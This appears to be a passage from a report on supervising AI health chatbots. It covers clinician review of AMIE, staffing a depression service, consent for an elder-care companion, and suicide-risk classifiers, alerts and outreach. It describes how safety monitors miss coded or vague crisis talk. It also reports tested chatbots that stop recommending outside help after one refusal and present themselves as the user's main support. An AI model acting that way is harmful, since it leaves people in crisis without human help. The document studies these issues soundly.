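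A plan that a clinician approves in week 1 may be wrong by week 5, so long-running support needs repeated approval. Palepu, Liévin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*, studied how well the AI system AMIE adapts a plan over time. For each of 100 cases, actors playing patients completed three text visits with AMIE and three with one of 21 primary care doctors, with about two days between visits. Specialists judged AMIE's management reasoning non-inferior to the doctors', meaning no worse by more than an agreed margin. According to Google, *Nature* has since published the research.

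AMIE kept a summary of the patient, a list of possible diagnoses and a current plan from one visit to the next, and it cited clinical guidelines for its recommendations. This would help a supervising clinician, who could compare this month's plan with last month's and look up the guideline behind any change. That would be much faster than rereading every conversation, although the clinician would still need to check a few summaries against the transcripts. The study compared AMIE with doctors, however, and did not test doctors supervising it.

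### Supervision in a real clinic

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested AMIE with real patients in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults at a Boston primary care practice each had one conversation with it up to five days before an urgent care appointment. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded both this study and Vedadi's.

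A doctor watched every patient's conversation with AMIE live through screen sharing, which is closer supervision than most services could afford. The doctor had to stop the conversation if there was an immediate concern that the patient or someone else would come to harm, if AMIE seriously distressed the patient, if the doctor saw a potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked to end it. Afterwards, the doctor spoke to the patient and corrected any errors.

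No doctor had to stop a conversation. The supervisor spoke to the patient three times, once to check for an emergency, which the patient did not have, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's statement that an operation the patient had already had was still to come.

A hundred conversations without a stop are encouraging, but the true rate of conversations that need stopping could still be fairly high. If it were 3%, a run of 100 without a stop would still happen about 5% of the time, and a service with 3,000 conversations a week would have 90 that needed stopping. The clinic also excluded patients with mental health complaints, and participants knew that a doctor was watching, which may have changed what they typed. Its safety record therefore can't be applied to the depression service.

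In the study, staff sent the transcript of each conversation, with a summary, to the clinician who would see the patient. In 16 of the 60 surveys they completed, clinicians reported that they had not had a chance to look at either document before the appointment. AMIE ran separately from the clinic's record system, so staff had to email the documents, and some clinicians said the emails arrived outside their usual preparation time. Clinicians returned only 61% of the surveys, and those who didn't reply may have read fewer of the documents.

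When a trainee doctor saw the patient, staff sent the transcript to the trainee but not to the supervising senior doctor. A provider should therefore check that the right person has opened a transcript in time, rather than rely on the system's record of sending it.

Live supervision also kept some people out, because patients needed a laptop or desktop computer to share their screens. Device problems prevented about 7% of those who enrolled from finishing. Older patients often needed more time. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* describes a larger study with Included Health, a US healthcare provider.

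### A wellness chatbot with clinicians on call

Alerts let a small team cover many users, because clinicians read only what the software flags. Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, tried this with 125 American adults who had at least mild symptoms of anxiety or depression. The mental health company Spring Health built the chatbot, employed most of the research team, and paid participants to use the chatbot for about an hour a week over two weeks.

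A program monitored the conversations for signs that someone might harm themselves or others, or be harmed by someone else. Its designers had made it highly sensitive because the chatbot was new. Each alert went immediately to the study's clinicians, who read the transcript within two hours and decided whether to phone the person or call for emergency help.

Ten participants triggered one alert each. Five of the alerts concerned possible self-harm, two harm to others and three harm from others. None met the team's threshold for a phone call. The self-harm alerts came from people who described fears of dying during a panic attack, worries about the death of a relative, or feelings of being a burden. None of these people expressed suicidal thoughts.

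The pilot shows that clinicians can meet a two-hour deadline for a small group over a fortnight. It can't show how well the arrangement works for people in danger, because the researchers excluded anyone with serious mental illness or with suicidal or self-harm thoughts in the previous two weeks. We also can't tell from the ten alerts how many worrying conversations the software missed. Symptoms of depression and anxiety both fell by about 0.32 standard deviations, but there was no comparison group, so some or all of this could be natural recovery.

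### Staffing the depression service

The depression service plans four conversations a week for each patient. If patients complete three on average and a clinician takes five minutes to read each transcript, reading all 3,000 transcripts from the 1,000 patients would take 250 hours a week. Over 12 weeks, that is three hours per patient, about as much clinician time as three therapy sessions. A commissioner might prefer to pay for the sessions instead.

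Approving every reply in advance would take even longer. The median participant in the Spring Health pilot had 7 sessions and exchanged 157 messages with the chatbot, or about 22 a session. At that rate, the depression service's 3,000 conversations would contain some 67,000 replies. If a clinician spent 15 seconds on each, approval would take about 280 hours a week. Someone would also have to be available whenever a patient wanted to talk.

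#### What a 5% sample leaves out

A random 5% sample contains 150 transcripts a week, which take 12.5 hours to read. Random sampling is a good way to find common faults. If an update causes the system to give poor advice in 2% of conversations, or 60 a week, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is about 95%.

A weekly sample of conversations is much more likely to miss rare dangers than common problems. If ten patients each mention suicidal thoughts in one conversation that week, there is about a 60% chance that the sample includes none of those conversations. Even if it includes one, a clinician who reads the sample on Friday may not see it until four days after it took place.

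Gradual change is also hard to see in a random sample. A patient who completes the course has 36 conversations, and reviewers read an average of 1.8 of them. About 16% of patients, or roughly 158 people, would finish the course without anyone reading any of their conversations. A reviewer who sees one conversation from week 3 and another from week 9 probably won't notice that the patient has stopped mentioning her friends.

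The provider could use the same 12.5 hours more carefully by reading every new patient's first conversation, which would catch misunderstandings about what the service is for. If patients join at a steady rate, about 83 start each week, and reading their first conversations takes about seven hours. Staff could choose the other 67 transcripts at random, since reading only suspicious ones would reveal only the problems they already expected.

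Automatic summaries would save more time. At a minute each, a clinician could read summaries of all 3,000 conversations in 50 hours. But the gallbladder case shows the risk of relying on them, because a clinician can't notice a symptom that the summary omits.

#### A combined arrangement

The provider could use each of the four arrangements where it works best. The number of safety alerts below is calculated by assuming that the depression service has the same rate as the pilot, which had ten alerts from 125 people in two weeks. The other numbers are invented or follow from the service's size.

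| Task | Number a week | Minutes each | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve changes to treatment plans | 100 | 6 | 10 |
| Read a 5% sample of transcripts | 150 | 5 | 12.5 |
| Review safety alerts | 40 | 10 | 6.7 |
| Meet patients in week 6 | 83 | 20 | 27.7 |

This takes about 57 hours a week, the work of one and a half full-time clinicians. Each patient takes 41 minutes over the whole course, including 20 minutes for the meeting. Phone calls after an alert would add to this.

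The alerts take less than seven hours to review, but they can arrive at any time. Meeting a two-hour deadline day and night requires someone to be available for all 168 hours of the week. If each clinician works 37.5 hours, that takes about four and a half clinicians, before allowing for holidays and illness. The provider can reduce the cost by sharing an on-call team with another service or by giving the staff on duty other work they can interrupt. If it can afford neither, it should tell patients plainly when nobody will read an alert.

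### How oversight becomes nominal

A service can have a named clinician, a dashboard and a weekly meeting without any of them affecting what happens to patients. Oversight usually loses its effect gradually, and this can happen even when the people involved are conscientious.

#### Trusting the machine too much

Automation bias, the excessive trust in machines that one of the FDA's advisers warned about, also leads people to overlook problems that a machine didn't flag. It can develop from experience. A nurse who has approved 200 sound plans reasonably expects the next one to be sound too, so she reads it faster.

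Suppose that 2 of the 100 plan changes she sees each week are wrong. If she catches nine out of ten wrong changes, she approves one about every five weeks. If she catches only half, she approves one every week. Her overall approval rate would be about 98% in the first case and 99% in the second, so her manager couldn't tell from it how carefully she was reading. For the same reason, the high acceptance rate in Vedadi's study is not by itself evidence of good oversight.

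The doctors who supervised AMIE in the Boston clinic warned that patients and clinicians might rely on it too much. They also mentioned anchoring, in which a clinician settles too early on the first diagnosis suggested. One remedy is for the nurse to write down her own impression of the patient before she opens the system's draft, although this adds time to every case.

The provider can also test her attention by adding drafts with known errors to her queue and blocking them from reaching patients. If she rejects only 12 of 20 such drafts, the queue may be too long for anyone to read properly. Her training should cover good drafts too, since the doctors in Vedadi's study sometimes made them worse.

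#### Too many alerts

A team that can handle 40 safety alerts a week may not cope when the provider adds notifications for poor sleep, missed exercises and low mood. If the total rises to 200 and each one takes ten minutes, staff would need about 33 hours a week. A team with ten hours available would have to leave most of them unanswered or close them without reading them properly. Before adding an alert, the provider should decide who will answer it, by when, and what that person might do as a result. Staff don't need an alert that wouldn't change what they do.

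#### No power to stop the service

Suppose the nurse notices after an update that the system has told three patients they can skip a tablet. She can phone those three, but the system will keep giving others the same advice until someone changes it. If only the software company can do that, and its office is closed until Monday, she lacks real oversight because she can't stop the problem. Supervising doctors in Vedadi's study described a milder version of this, saying that the interface gave them too few ways to contact the patient or escalate a case.

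The depression service could let any clinician pause the system for one patient immediately. The clinician on duty could also switch off a particular function for everyone until a manager reviews the decision the next morning. Patients would see a short explanation and a phone number. An unnecessary pause might mean missing an evening's exercises, but that is a minor loss if staff would otherwise hesitate to pause the system.

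#### Unclear liability

Clinicians need to know what they will answer for if something goes wrong. Under Vedadi and colleagues' proposal, the supervising doctor remains accountable for the clinical decision. This is clear, but it could leave one doctor answering for errors in software she did not choose, while working at a pace somebody else set.

Concern about liability may deter clinicians from recommending chatbots. Goldie, Dennis and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 Australian mental health practitioners for *Practitioner Perspectives on the Uses of Generative AI Chatbots*. After watching a demonstration, 12 of the 22 who gave a rating said they were likely to recommend a chatbot to a client. One practitioner compared it with recommending an unapproved treatment, "because then we basically have liability". The study used a small convenience sample, but a provider that depends on clinicians'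 cooperation should expect them to ask about liability.

A law can require a human reviewer, as California's vetoed SB 903 would have done for therapeutic decisions, without ensuring that the reviewer has time to read the material. A contract could be more specific by making the clinician responsible for her judgement of the material she saw, and the provider responsible for her workload and for any material it failed to show her. Courts may divide responsibility differently, so both sides need legal and insurance advice before the service starts. They also need a record of who saw what, when, and what they decided.

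### What a daughter may see

The 82-year-old woman with the home companion has no clinical team reading her conversations, so her daughter, who phones on Sundays, may be the only person who could notice a problem. The nearest real product is probably ElliQ, a talking tabletop companion for older people from Intuition Robotics. Providers of such devices have to decide how much a relative can learn from them about the user.

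It makes sense to base the daughter's oversight on what she could usefully do. If her mother hasn't answered the device all morning, the daughter can phone a neighbour. She can do much less with a transcript of her mother's remarks about a television programme. The settings below are one possible starting point, and the mother could change them.

| Information | What the daughter receives |
|---|---|
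| Her mother asks for help | An immediate call, then a call to a second contact if she doesn't answer |
| No response to the device by 11 a.m. | A message the same day |
| Tablet reminders | A message after two unconfirmed reminders in a row |
| Conversations | Nothing, unless her mother asks the device to pass something on |
| The software's guesses about mood | Nothing |

Even the simple items need careful interpretation. A confirmed tablet reminder means only that the mother said she had taken the tablet, and she may not have. Guesses about mood are harder still to interpret, and the daughter has no training in how to do so.

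People who expect someone else to read their conversations may say less. In *CAREMIRROR*, Shi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 current or former carers of people with dementia, 11 of them relatives. The carers tried a prototype that tracked their own mood, offered a chatbot and could share information with clinicians. One participant said that if it reported automatically to his doctor, "I might be less willing to have an honest conversation with it." He wanted the system to ask permission before sharing. Another wanted to set rules at the start about what clinicians could see.

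The study concerned carers' own feelings and a prototype they tried once, so it is only indirect evidence about an elderly mother. But she may have even more reason to want control, because her daughter could be the person she is complaining about. If she becomes guarded with the device, she may also stop mentioning things her daughter would want to know, such as a fall.

The carers valued sharing most when it led to useful follow-up. Shi and colleagues warn that a system meant for occasional review should not imply that a clinician will respond immediately. The same applies at home, where a mother who falls may lie on the floor and wait if she thinks her daughter is always watching. She needs to know that her daughter checks the app only in the evening, and that if she falls she has to ask for help or press an alarm button.

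The daughter has limits too. Participants in the CareMirror study rated burnout among their most serious concerns, at 4.07 on a five-point scale, and one described the repeated check-ins as another item on a to-do list. An app that interrupts the daughter at work ten times a day could burden her in the same way. She should be able to hand over to a second contact when she is ill or on holiday, if her mother has agreed to that person.

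### Who consents, and for how long

When a daughter buys a device for her mother and sets it up, the mother still decides what it shares, as long as she is able to. The provider should ask her about each kind of information separately instead of using one general consent form, because she may be happy for her daughter to know about missed tablets but not to read her conversations. This is best done when the daughter is out of the room, since some parents will agree to almost anything to stop their children worrying.

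Advance care planning, a useful model for later care, lets people record their wishes about future treatment in case they lose the ability to decide. In *Redistributing Voice and Responsibility*, Sim and Choo (2026) discuss prototypes of AI agents that would represent the wishes of a person who has lost that ability. Participants in their earlier research asked whether such an agent would make the decision they would have made or the one it calculated to be right. They distrusted systems that seemed to reinterpret or improve their stated preferences, and preferred systems with a narrow, clearly defined role.

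Sim and Choo argue that a stable record of someone's wishes can ease the burden on relatives who later have to decide for them, as long as it remains clear that the relatives are deciding. Their short workshop paper interprets earlier studies, so it supports a design principle more than a prediction. They also discuss software that suggests replies for peer supporters to use. Peer supporters draw on their own experience of mental illness to help others. Prompts could reduce the strain on them, but directive suggestions risked shifting responsibility away from them.

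In the home companion, this would mean storing the mother's own words with the date. She might say in March, "Tell my daughter if I fall, but not if I've had a cry." If her daughter asks for mood reports two years later, the app can show her that sentence. It should not infer that her mother would probably have changed her mind. If the daughter and a doctor eventually decide to share more, they should record their reasons and keep the original words.

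#### Renewing consent as memory fails

The woman's agreement in March may mean little two years later if she has forgotten that the device shares anything. The provider could ask her again every six months, and also after a hospital stay or a new diagnosis that affects memory. "What can your daughter find out from this device?" is a better question than "Are you still happy with this?" because she can't simply say yes, and her answer shows whether she understands the arrangement.

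Her ability to decide may depend on the question and the time of day. In the morning, she might understand that her daughter hears about missed tablets, but be unable to follow how long a company stores recordings. If she gives one confused answer in the evening, someone should therefore talk with her again, using simpler words and allowing more time.

If she still can't explain a particular choice, a qualified professional should assess whether she can make it. Who may then decide for her depends on local law and any documents she has signed. Her daughter doesn't automatically gain that authority by being her daughter or paying for the subscription. Until someone settles the question, the device should share no more than it did before.

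A person's reactions still matter after she loses the ability to give formal consent. If she unplugs the device every afternoon, that is a reason to ask what she dislikes about it. But Meng and colleagues found fewer complaints among people with more severe impairment, so the absence of complaints can't count as renewed consent.

### When help becomes surveillance

The same information can be used to help the mother or to control her. Suppose the tablet record shows three missed doses, and her daughter phones to ask whether the new packaging is difficult to open. Her mother agreed to the record being used for this purpose. If the daughter later shows it to her brother as proof that their mother must move into a care home, she is using it in a way her mother never agreed to. The move may be necessary, but the family should discuss it with their mother and ask for a proper assessment.

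Secrecy is another warning sign. The device could keep a list of what the daughter has looked at and read it out when her mother asks: "Your daughter opened your medication record on Tuesday evening." If the daughter would be embarrassed for her mother to hear that, she probably shouldn't have opened the record. Her mother also needs a simple way to stop sharing for an afternoon without explaining why, perhaps a switch that leaves the medication reminders and the call for help working.

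The companion may also pick up visitors who haven't agreed to be recorded, such as a neighbour who drops in to talk about her divorce. The safest setting is for the companion to listen only when the mother speaks to it directly, and to show clearly when the microphone is on.

Oversight could also reduce the contact it is supposed to support. A green tick in the app every morning may reassure a daughter so much that she starts to skip her Sunday call to her mother, although the tick only shows that her mother said yes to a reminder. She could open the app only after they have spoken, so that she hears about the week from her mother first.

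## Recognising a crisis and reaching a human helper

A patient who mentions suicide may need a human within minutes, so a service has to decide in advance who does what. Suppose Denise, a patient in week 5 of the depression service, is filling in her sleep diary in the app at nine in the evening when she writes that her sons would manage better without her. The software has to recognise that she may be thinking of suicide and alert a clinician, who has to judge how urgent the alert is and then reach her. Denise may not answer the phone, or may not want help when she does.

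### Noticing the first sign

Every two weeks Denise completes the PHQ-9, whose ninth question asks how often she has had thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting herself. Any answer above "not at all" can trigger an alert. She last completed the questionnaire on Thursday, so on Tuesday evening the service depends on software that scans her conversations for signs of a crisis.

In *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026) tested a procedure for detecting risk among users of Sona, a mental health chatbot that people can speak or type to. Sona was instructed to respond to direct statements about suicide, and to ask a direct safety question when several indirect signs, such as hopelessness and social withdrawal, appeared together. After each conversation, a separate classifier built on the language model Claude Opus 4.7 checked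 the transcript and alerted clinicians if it found evidence of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or imminent harm to others. The classifier also received summaries of up to five earlier conversations, but it could send an alert only if there was evidence in the new one.

Waiting until the conversation ends gives the classifier more context but can delay the alert. If Denise mentions her sons at 9:05 and keeps writing until 9:40, no clinician will hear of it before 9:40. Ash, Slingshot AI's chatbot, has a classifier that monitors users' messages continuously. The depression service should do the same, because a half-hour delay could matter to someone in danger.

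#### No agreed "evidence-based" method

Nearly a dozen American states now require companion chatbots to detect suicidal statements, and several of their laws call for "evidence-based methods". In *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, an article for the Future of Privacy Forum, Hanson knows of no method that is scalable, highly accurate or universally validated outside strict clinical settings. Brief surveys several times a day work only if people answer them, and researchers disagree about which signals best predict danger. Connecticut instead uses the wording "clinical best practices and expertise", which leaves much the same uncertainty.

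Language models tend to recognise explicit statements of intent but are inconsistent with vague or passive ones. Hanson describes a test in which a user wondered about death without mentioning how or when it would happen. The model treated this as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources. Denise's remark about her sons is similarly vague.

Clinicians' judgements may not be a firm standard. *DistressBench* (2026), a set of 718 simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, reports that clinicians' safety labels for individual turns were unreliable. If so, a provider can't prove much by scoring its software one message at a time. It can at least publish which conversations it tested, how it defined a crisis and how many cases it missed.

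### How many alerts are real

Glasner and colleagues tested Sona's classifier on CRADLE-Dialogue, a set of conversations that four clinical experts had labelled. The classifier raised an alert for all 58 conversations with active suicidal thoughts, and for only 2 of the 309 (about 0.6%) with no sign of a crisis. Because the samples were small, the true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 93.8%, and the false alarm rate anywhere between 0.2% and 2.3%.

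Even a classifier this accurate can produce more false alarms than true detections when real cases are rare. If 1% of 1,000 conversations contain active suicidal thoughts, it should detect all 10 and flag about 6 of the other 990 (990 × 2/309 ≈ 6.4). If only 0.1% do, it will still raise about 6 false alarms, but for just one real case. The ranges below reflect the confidence limits.

| Conversations with active suicidal thoughts | True alerts per 1,000 | False alerts per 1,000 | Share of alerts that are real |
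|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 10 (9.4 to 10) | About 6 (2 to 23) | 61% |
| 0.1% | About 1 | About 6 (2 to 23) | 13% |

An accurate crisis filter can still raise mostly false alerts when crises are rare. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) reports a filter that detected 96.7% of suicide-related cases and correctly passed 97.8% of the rest. In its test data, 87.5% of the suicide alerts were correct, because such cases were common there. If 1% of conversations were suicide-related, the filter would raise about 10 true and 22 false alerts per 1,000 conversations, so only 31% of its alerts would be correct. At 0.1%, only 4% would be.

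The 1% assumption is plausible for a mental health chatbot. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) had clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations with Ash without seeing how the software had classified them. Six conversations (1%) contained suicidal thoughts or self-injury. A language model used for auditing flagged those six and five others, so 55% of its flags were correct. Active suicidal thoughts alone would be rarer, because the clinicians' definition was broader. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, and the conversations came from users who had agreed to share their data.

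#### Why test results may not carry over

CRADLE-Dialogue comes from the same project as *CRADLE Bench* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from Reddit posts. Many of the posts came from forums about suicide, self-harm and abuse, and only 28% of the labels in the test set were "no crisis". People who post in such forums usually set out to describe what is wrong, whereas Denise mentioned her sons in half a sentence while filling in a sleep diary.

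The Sona test also left out ambiguous conversations. Its 309 negative examples contained no signal that would have justified an alert, whereas a real service also has to handle gallows humour, grief and people describing a crisis from years ago. Byun and colleagues defined active suicidal thoughts narrowly, as explicit intent, method or preparation. A perfect score on such clear-cut conversations doesn't show that the classifier would flag Denise.

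Real users can also express danger in ways that test designers wouldn't think of. One Ash user had explained a private code in which shapes stood for self-harm and colours for levels of risk. Ash's safety classifier missed later messages in this code, but the chatbot interpreted them correctly and provided crisis resources. In an audit of 20,000 conversations, Stamatis and colleagues found 80 involving suicidal thoughts or self-injury that the classifier had missed. The chatbot had provided crisis resources in 77 of them. This supports having two separate safeguards, although people who are shown a crisis line's number may not call it.

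#### Sorting the alerts

Triage means deciding which alerts need action first. The depression service could expect its 3,000 weekly conversations to produce about 30 true and 19 false alerts if the rate is 1%, or 3 true and 19 false if it is 0.1%. The higher total, 49, exceeds the 40 its staffing plan allows for.

The questionnaire could add more alerts. In the first phase of the Sona study, 13% of people gave an answer above zero to the ninth question. If 13% of the depression service's 1,000 patients did so each fortnight, staff would have another 65 alerts a week to review, which would take nearly 11 hours at ten minutes each. The actual number could be lower, because the service doesn't admit people with current suicidal thoughts.

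A provider with too many false alarms to review may raise its threshold for an alert. The Ash audit ran its model four times on each conversation, and at first clinicians reviewed any unresolved conversation flagged at least once. They later required three flags because they couldn't sustainably review all the false alarms. Stamatis and colleagues had some evidence that this was safe, since none of the 318 earlier conversations with one or two flags turned out to be a crisis in which no crisis resources were offered. Without such a check, a provider that raises its threshold can't tell whether it is missing people in crisis.

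### What the system does in the meantime

Denise is still looking at her phone while the clinician on duty reads the alert. Many systems switch immediately to a crisis script. *From Needs Assessment to Pre-Trial Specification* (Lo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such script in CARES-MDD, a Cantonese chatbot designed to support people with depression alongside their usual psychiatric care in Hong Kong. When the chatbot detected terms such as "death" or "giving up", it suspended the conversation and showed a fixed page of crisis hotlines.

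Ten adults with depression and eight clinicians tried the chatbot. Some users found the override abrupt, particularly when they set it off with 死啦, an everyday exclamation that contains the word for death but means "oh no". Others said it interrupted them when more listening might have helped. The clinicians considered automatic safety measures essential but criticised this one as a "binary interrupt". The software could only turn the override on or off, whereas a human therapist decides from moment to moment whether to keep listening to someone in distress or call for help.

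Opinions of the safety features varied widely in this small group. Lo and colleagues had excluded anyone at acute risk of suicide, so the critics were not the people for whom the hotline page mattered most. The study shows that an override can annoy people and interrupt a useful conversation, but it did not compare an abrupt switch with a gentler, graduated response, so it does not show that a graduated response prevents more harm.

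Clinicians can approve every word of a fixed script, testers can check that it appears, and the model can't improvise something dangerous. However, if an exclamation ends the conversation, the user may learn to avoid certain words, which would make later danger harder to detect. Lo and colleagues propose displaying the hotlines beside the conversation instead of ending it. Ash already does something similar. The classifier triggers a banner with crisis resources, and the chatbot can continue.

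The depression service could combine fixed safety information with a graduated response. The deadlines here are illustrative.

| What the patient expresses | What the system does | What the clinician does |
|---|---|---|
| An ambiguous phrase or exclamation | Asks what the patient meant and continues | Nothing, unless the answer causes concern |
| Hopelessness, or feeling like a burden | Asks directly about suicidal thoughts and shows crisis numbers beside the conversation | Reads the conversation within 30 minutes and decides whether to call that day |
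| Current suicidal thoughts, with no intent to act | Pauses the exercise, explains that a clinician will call, and stays available | Calls within 15 minutes, then texts |
| Intent to act soon | Gives the emergency number first and encourages the patient to get near another person | Calls at once while a colleague prepares to contact others |

Denise's remark belongs in the second row, so the system asks, "Are you having thoughts of suicide?" She replies, "Sometimes. I won't do anything tonight." That moves her to the third row, and the clinician on duty, Omar, starts to dial. The system shouldn't move her back to an earlier row on its own if she then changes the subject to her sleep diary.

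### Getting hold of the patient

Glasner and colleagues ran their study in two phases with different groups of people, whom they recruited through online research platforms.

| | Phase 1, April 2026 | Phase 2, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People screened | 624 | 650, with at least mild depression or anxiety |
| Source of alerts | Questionnaire | Questionnaire and conversations |
| Positive at the first screening | 81 (13%) | 133 (20.5%) |
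| People with at least one alert | 81 (13%) | 172 (26.5%) over 30 days |
| Clinicians on duty | 8 a.m. to 7:30 p.m. Eastern time, Monday to Friday | 24 hours a day, five days a week |
| Average time from alert to first attempt | 11.2 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| People reached | 25 (31%) | 73 (42.4%) |

After each positive screening, a pop-up message gave the user crisis numbers and told them to expect contact from the Sona team. Clinicians received an alert in a shared Slack channel, where the first to respond posted an "eyes" emoji so that colleagues knew someone had taken the case. That clinician phoned the user and asked four standard questions about recent suicidal thoughts and past attempts. If the user answered yes to any of them, the clinician asked a fifth question, whether they were having thoughts of suicide right now. Users who needed it went through a longer assessment and wrote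 a safety plan with the clinician.

If nobody answered, the clinician emailed crisis resources and tried up to three more calls over the next three days. In phase 2 the team could also text. The software kept reminding clinicians until they recorded what happened, and all 365 alerts across the two phases had a documented outcome.

The clinicians responded quickly on average, but Glasner and colleagues could calculate the delay for only 91 of the 284 alerts in phase 2. The longest of these delays was 58 minutes, so the average probably leaves out any weekend alert that waited until Monday. Eight of the 50 alerts from conversations arrived at a weekend, when no clinicians were on duty. The team could schedule the questionnaire for staffed hours but could not control when someone confided in Sona.

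Text messages probably helped to raise the share of people reached. Of the 98 successful contacts in phase 2, 58 were by phone, 28 by text and 5 by email, with the method unrecorded for the rest. But the phase 2 group also had longer clinical cover, and one person could trigger several alerts, which gave the team more chances to reach them. Clinicians reached the person after 35% of alerts.

Most of the people reached were not in immediate danger. In phase 1, 22 people answered the standard questions, and 7 reported recent suicidal thoughts or a past attempt but no current thoughts. In phase 2, clinicians completed 71 assessments with 53 people. Thirty assessments were negative, 40 were positive without current suicidal thoughts, and 1 was acute. Fifteen people wrote safety plans. Many already had mental health care, including 18 of the 25 people reached in phase 1, so a clinician might often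 do better to involve the person's own therapist.

The study had no comparison group and can't establish whether the calls prevented any harm. The authors also had ties to the product. Their affiliations include the clinical affairs department of Digital Therapeutics, Inc., and they describe the procedure as Sona's standing safety protocol.

#### What the share reached means for the alerts

In the example of 1,000 conversations with 10 true alerts, a team that reached 42.4% of people would speak to about 4 of the 10. At the phase 1 rate, it would speak to 3. If only one person had active suicidal thoughts, the team would probably not reach them. These estimates assume that people in danger answer as often as everyone else, which nobody has established.

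A provider may therefore gain more from better outreach than from a better classifier. Improving detection from 94% to 100% would let staff speak to about 3 more of every 100 people in danger, while raising the share reached from 42% to 60% would add nearly 20. Cheap ways to reach more people include checking phone numbers at enrolment, asking patients whether they prefer a call or a text, and calling from a number they have already saved.

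#### Users who didn't expect a call

Glasner and colleagues interviewed seven people who had triggered an alert. Several were surprised that a human called, including some who remembered being told this might happen. One had expected an automated message, and another thought the product would be "100% ChatGPT". The interviewees mostly appreciated the contact, even when they felt they didn't need it. But one was uneasy about giving an emergency contact's number to a stranger who had phoned without warning.

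People who ignored the calls might have been less positive. The interviewees suggested a page at sign-up, separate from the terms of service, and an estimate of how soon someone would call. The depression service could also have a clinician make a short introductory call in week 1, so that Denise knows Omar's voice before she needs him.

### When the user says no

Denise doesn't answer Omar's call, but she is still using the app. This is common. In phase 1 of the Sona study, 48 of the 56 people whom clinicians never reached had at least one more conversation with the chatbot. So the system can encourage her to accept help, if it has instructions for what to do when she refuses.

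*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 chatbots from eight companies in 2,550 scripted conversations, 150 with each chatbot. A simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and refused up to ten recommendations to seek outside help, with lines such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you." The user then changed the subject to medieval history.

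Almost all of the chatbots' first replies (99.7%) recommended outside help, but the chatbots differed widely in how long they kept recommending it after refusals. Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 refusals, while Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped after the first. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped after one refusal in at least half of their conversations. In all five product lines with two versions, the newer version stopped recommending help sooner, although the change was small in three.

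Persistence in recommending help is a poor measure of quality on its own. Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about the user's safety in only 2% of its replies after a refusal, while Claude Opus 5.5 asked in all of them. But the chatbots that stopped recommending help sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. Claude Opus 5, for example, answered a first refusal with "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." This may comfort someone for an evening, but it doesn't help them reach another person.

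The chatbots rarely asked why the user had refused. Of 8,818 replies that urged outside help, only 173 (2%) asked what stood in the way. Programmes that train the public to help a suicidal person include this question as part of persuading the person to get help, because many obstacles have a practical solution. For example, someone who can't afford a therapist may not know that a crisis line is free.

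The simulated user had no history and never explained or softened a refusal, though a real person might. Nepal and colleagues also tested the underlying models without the instructions and safety features that a company may add to its app. They don't claim to know how persistent a chatbot should be, and no trial has compared the options. For a service with clinicians on duty, asking about obstacles is still worth trying, since it takes one sentence and gives the clinician useful information.

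In Denise's case, the system says, "Omar tried to ring you. Is something making it hard to talk right now?" She says her sons are asleep in the next room and she is afraid he will send the police. The system asks whether it may tell Omar this, and she agrees. She answers when he texts her, "You don't need to talk aloud. I'd like to ask you a few questions here. I'd only involve emergency services if I thought your life was in danger and we couldn't keep you safe together."

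### Telling someone the user has chosen

If Denise had ignored the text as well, Omar might have turned to a trusted contact. ChatGPT has offered a trusted contact feature since May 2026, and OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes its five steps.

1. An adult user names one other adult in the settings.
2. That person receives an invitation that explains the role, and the feature becomes active only if they accept within a week.
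3. Automated monitoring looks for talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern. If it finds any, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways for the user to start that conversation first.
4. A small team of trained people reviews the situation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers see a serious concern, the contact receives a short email, text or app notification. It mentions that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way, asks the contact to check in, and links to advice on how to talk about it.

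The notification contains no transcript or details of the conversation. The user can change or remove the contact at any time, and contacts can remove themselves.

Several of these choices are sensible. The contact has agreed to the role, human review should prevent some false alarms, and the user gets a chance to speak first. But OpenAI's announcement gives no figures on how often reviewers meet the one-hour target or whether notifications help. An hour is long compared with Sona's 11 minutes, and the contact may be asleep when the message arrives. People who have nobody to name may need the feature most, but they can't use it.

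#### Unsafe contacts

A trusted contact can stop being safe. Suppose Denise had named her husband as her trusted contact in week 1 and left him in week 4 after he threatened her. A message to him in week 5 would tell him that she was vulnerable and perhaps alone. If he controlled her phone, he might also have pressed her to name him.

The depression service could ask about the contact in private, at enrolment and every few weeks after that: "Is there anyone we should never call?" Before contacting anyone, Omar should check whether Denise has changed her answer. If he speaks to her sister instead, he only needs to say that he is worried and would like someone to be with Denise. He doesn't have to repeat what she wrote about her sons.

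#### Privacy and false alarms

Detecting danger means analysing some of the most private things people write. Hanson points out that Washington and Connecticut restrict how companies use health information they infer about people, which would include a program's conclusion that someone is suicidal. Safety rules may therefore require a provider to draw inferences that privacy rules make hard to use or store. Glasner and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have concealed their suicidal thoughts because they knew a clinician might call.

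Users who tried the Hong Kong chatbot supported oversight by clinicians, provided that they could use pseudonyms and keep intimate details from their own psychiatrist. But a clinician who knows only a pseudonym can't phone a user in a crisis. The service would have to store real names and phone numbers separately, let the clinician on duty open them only after an alert, and explain this arrangement to users at the start.

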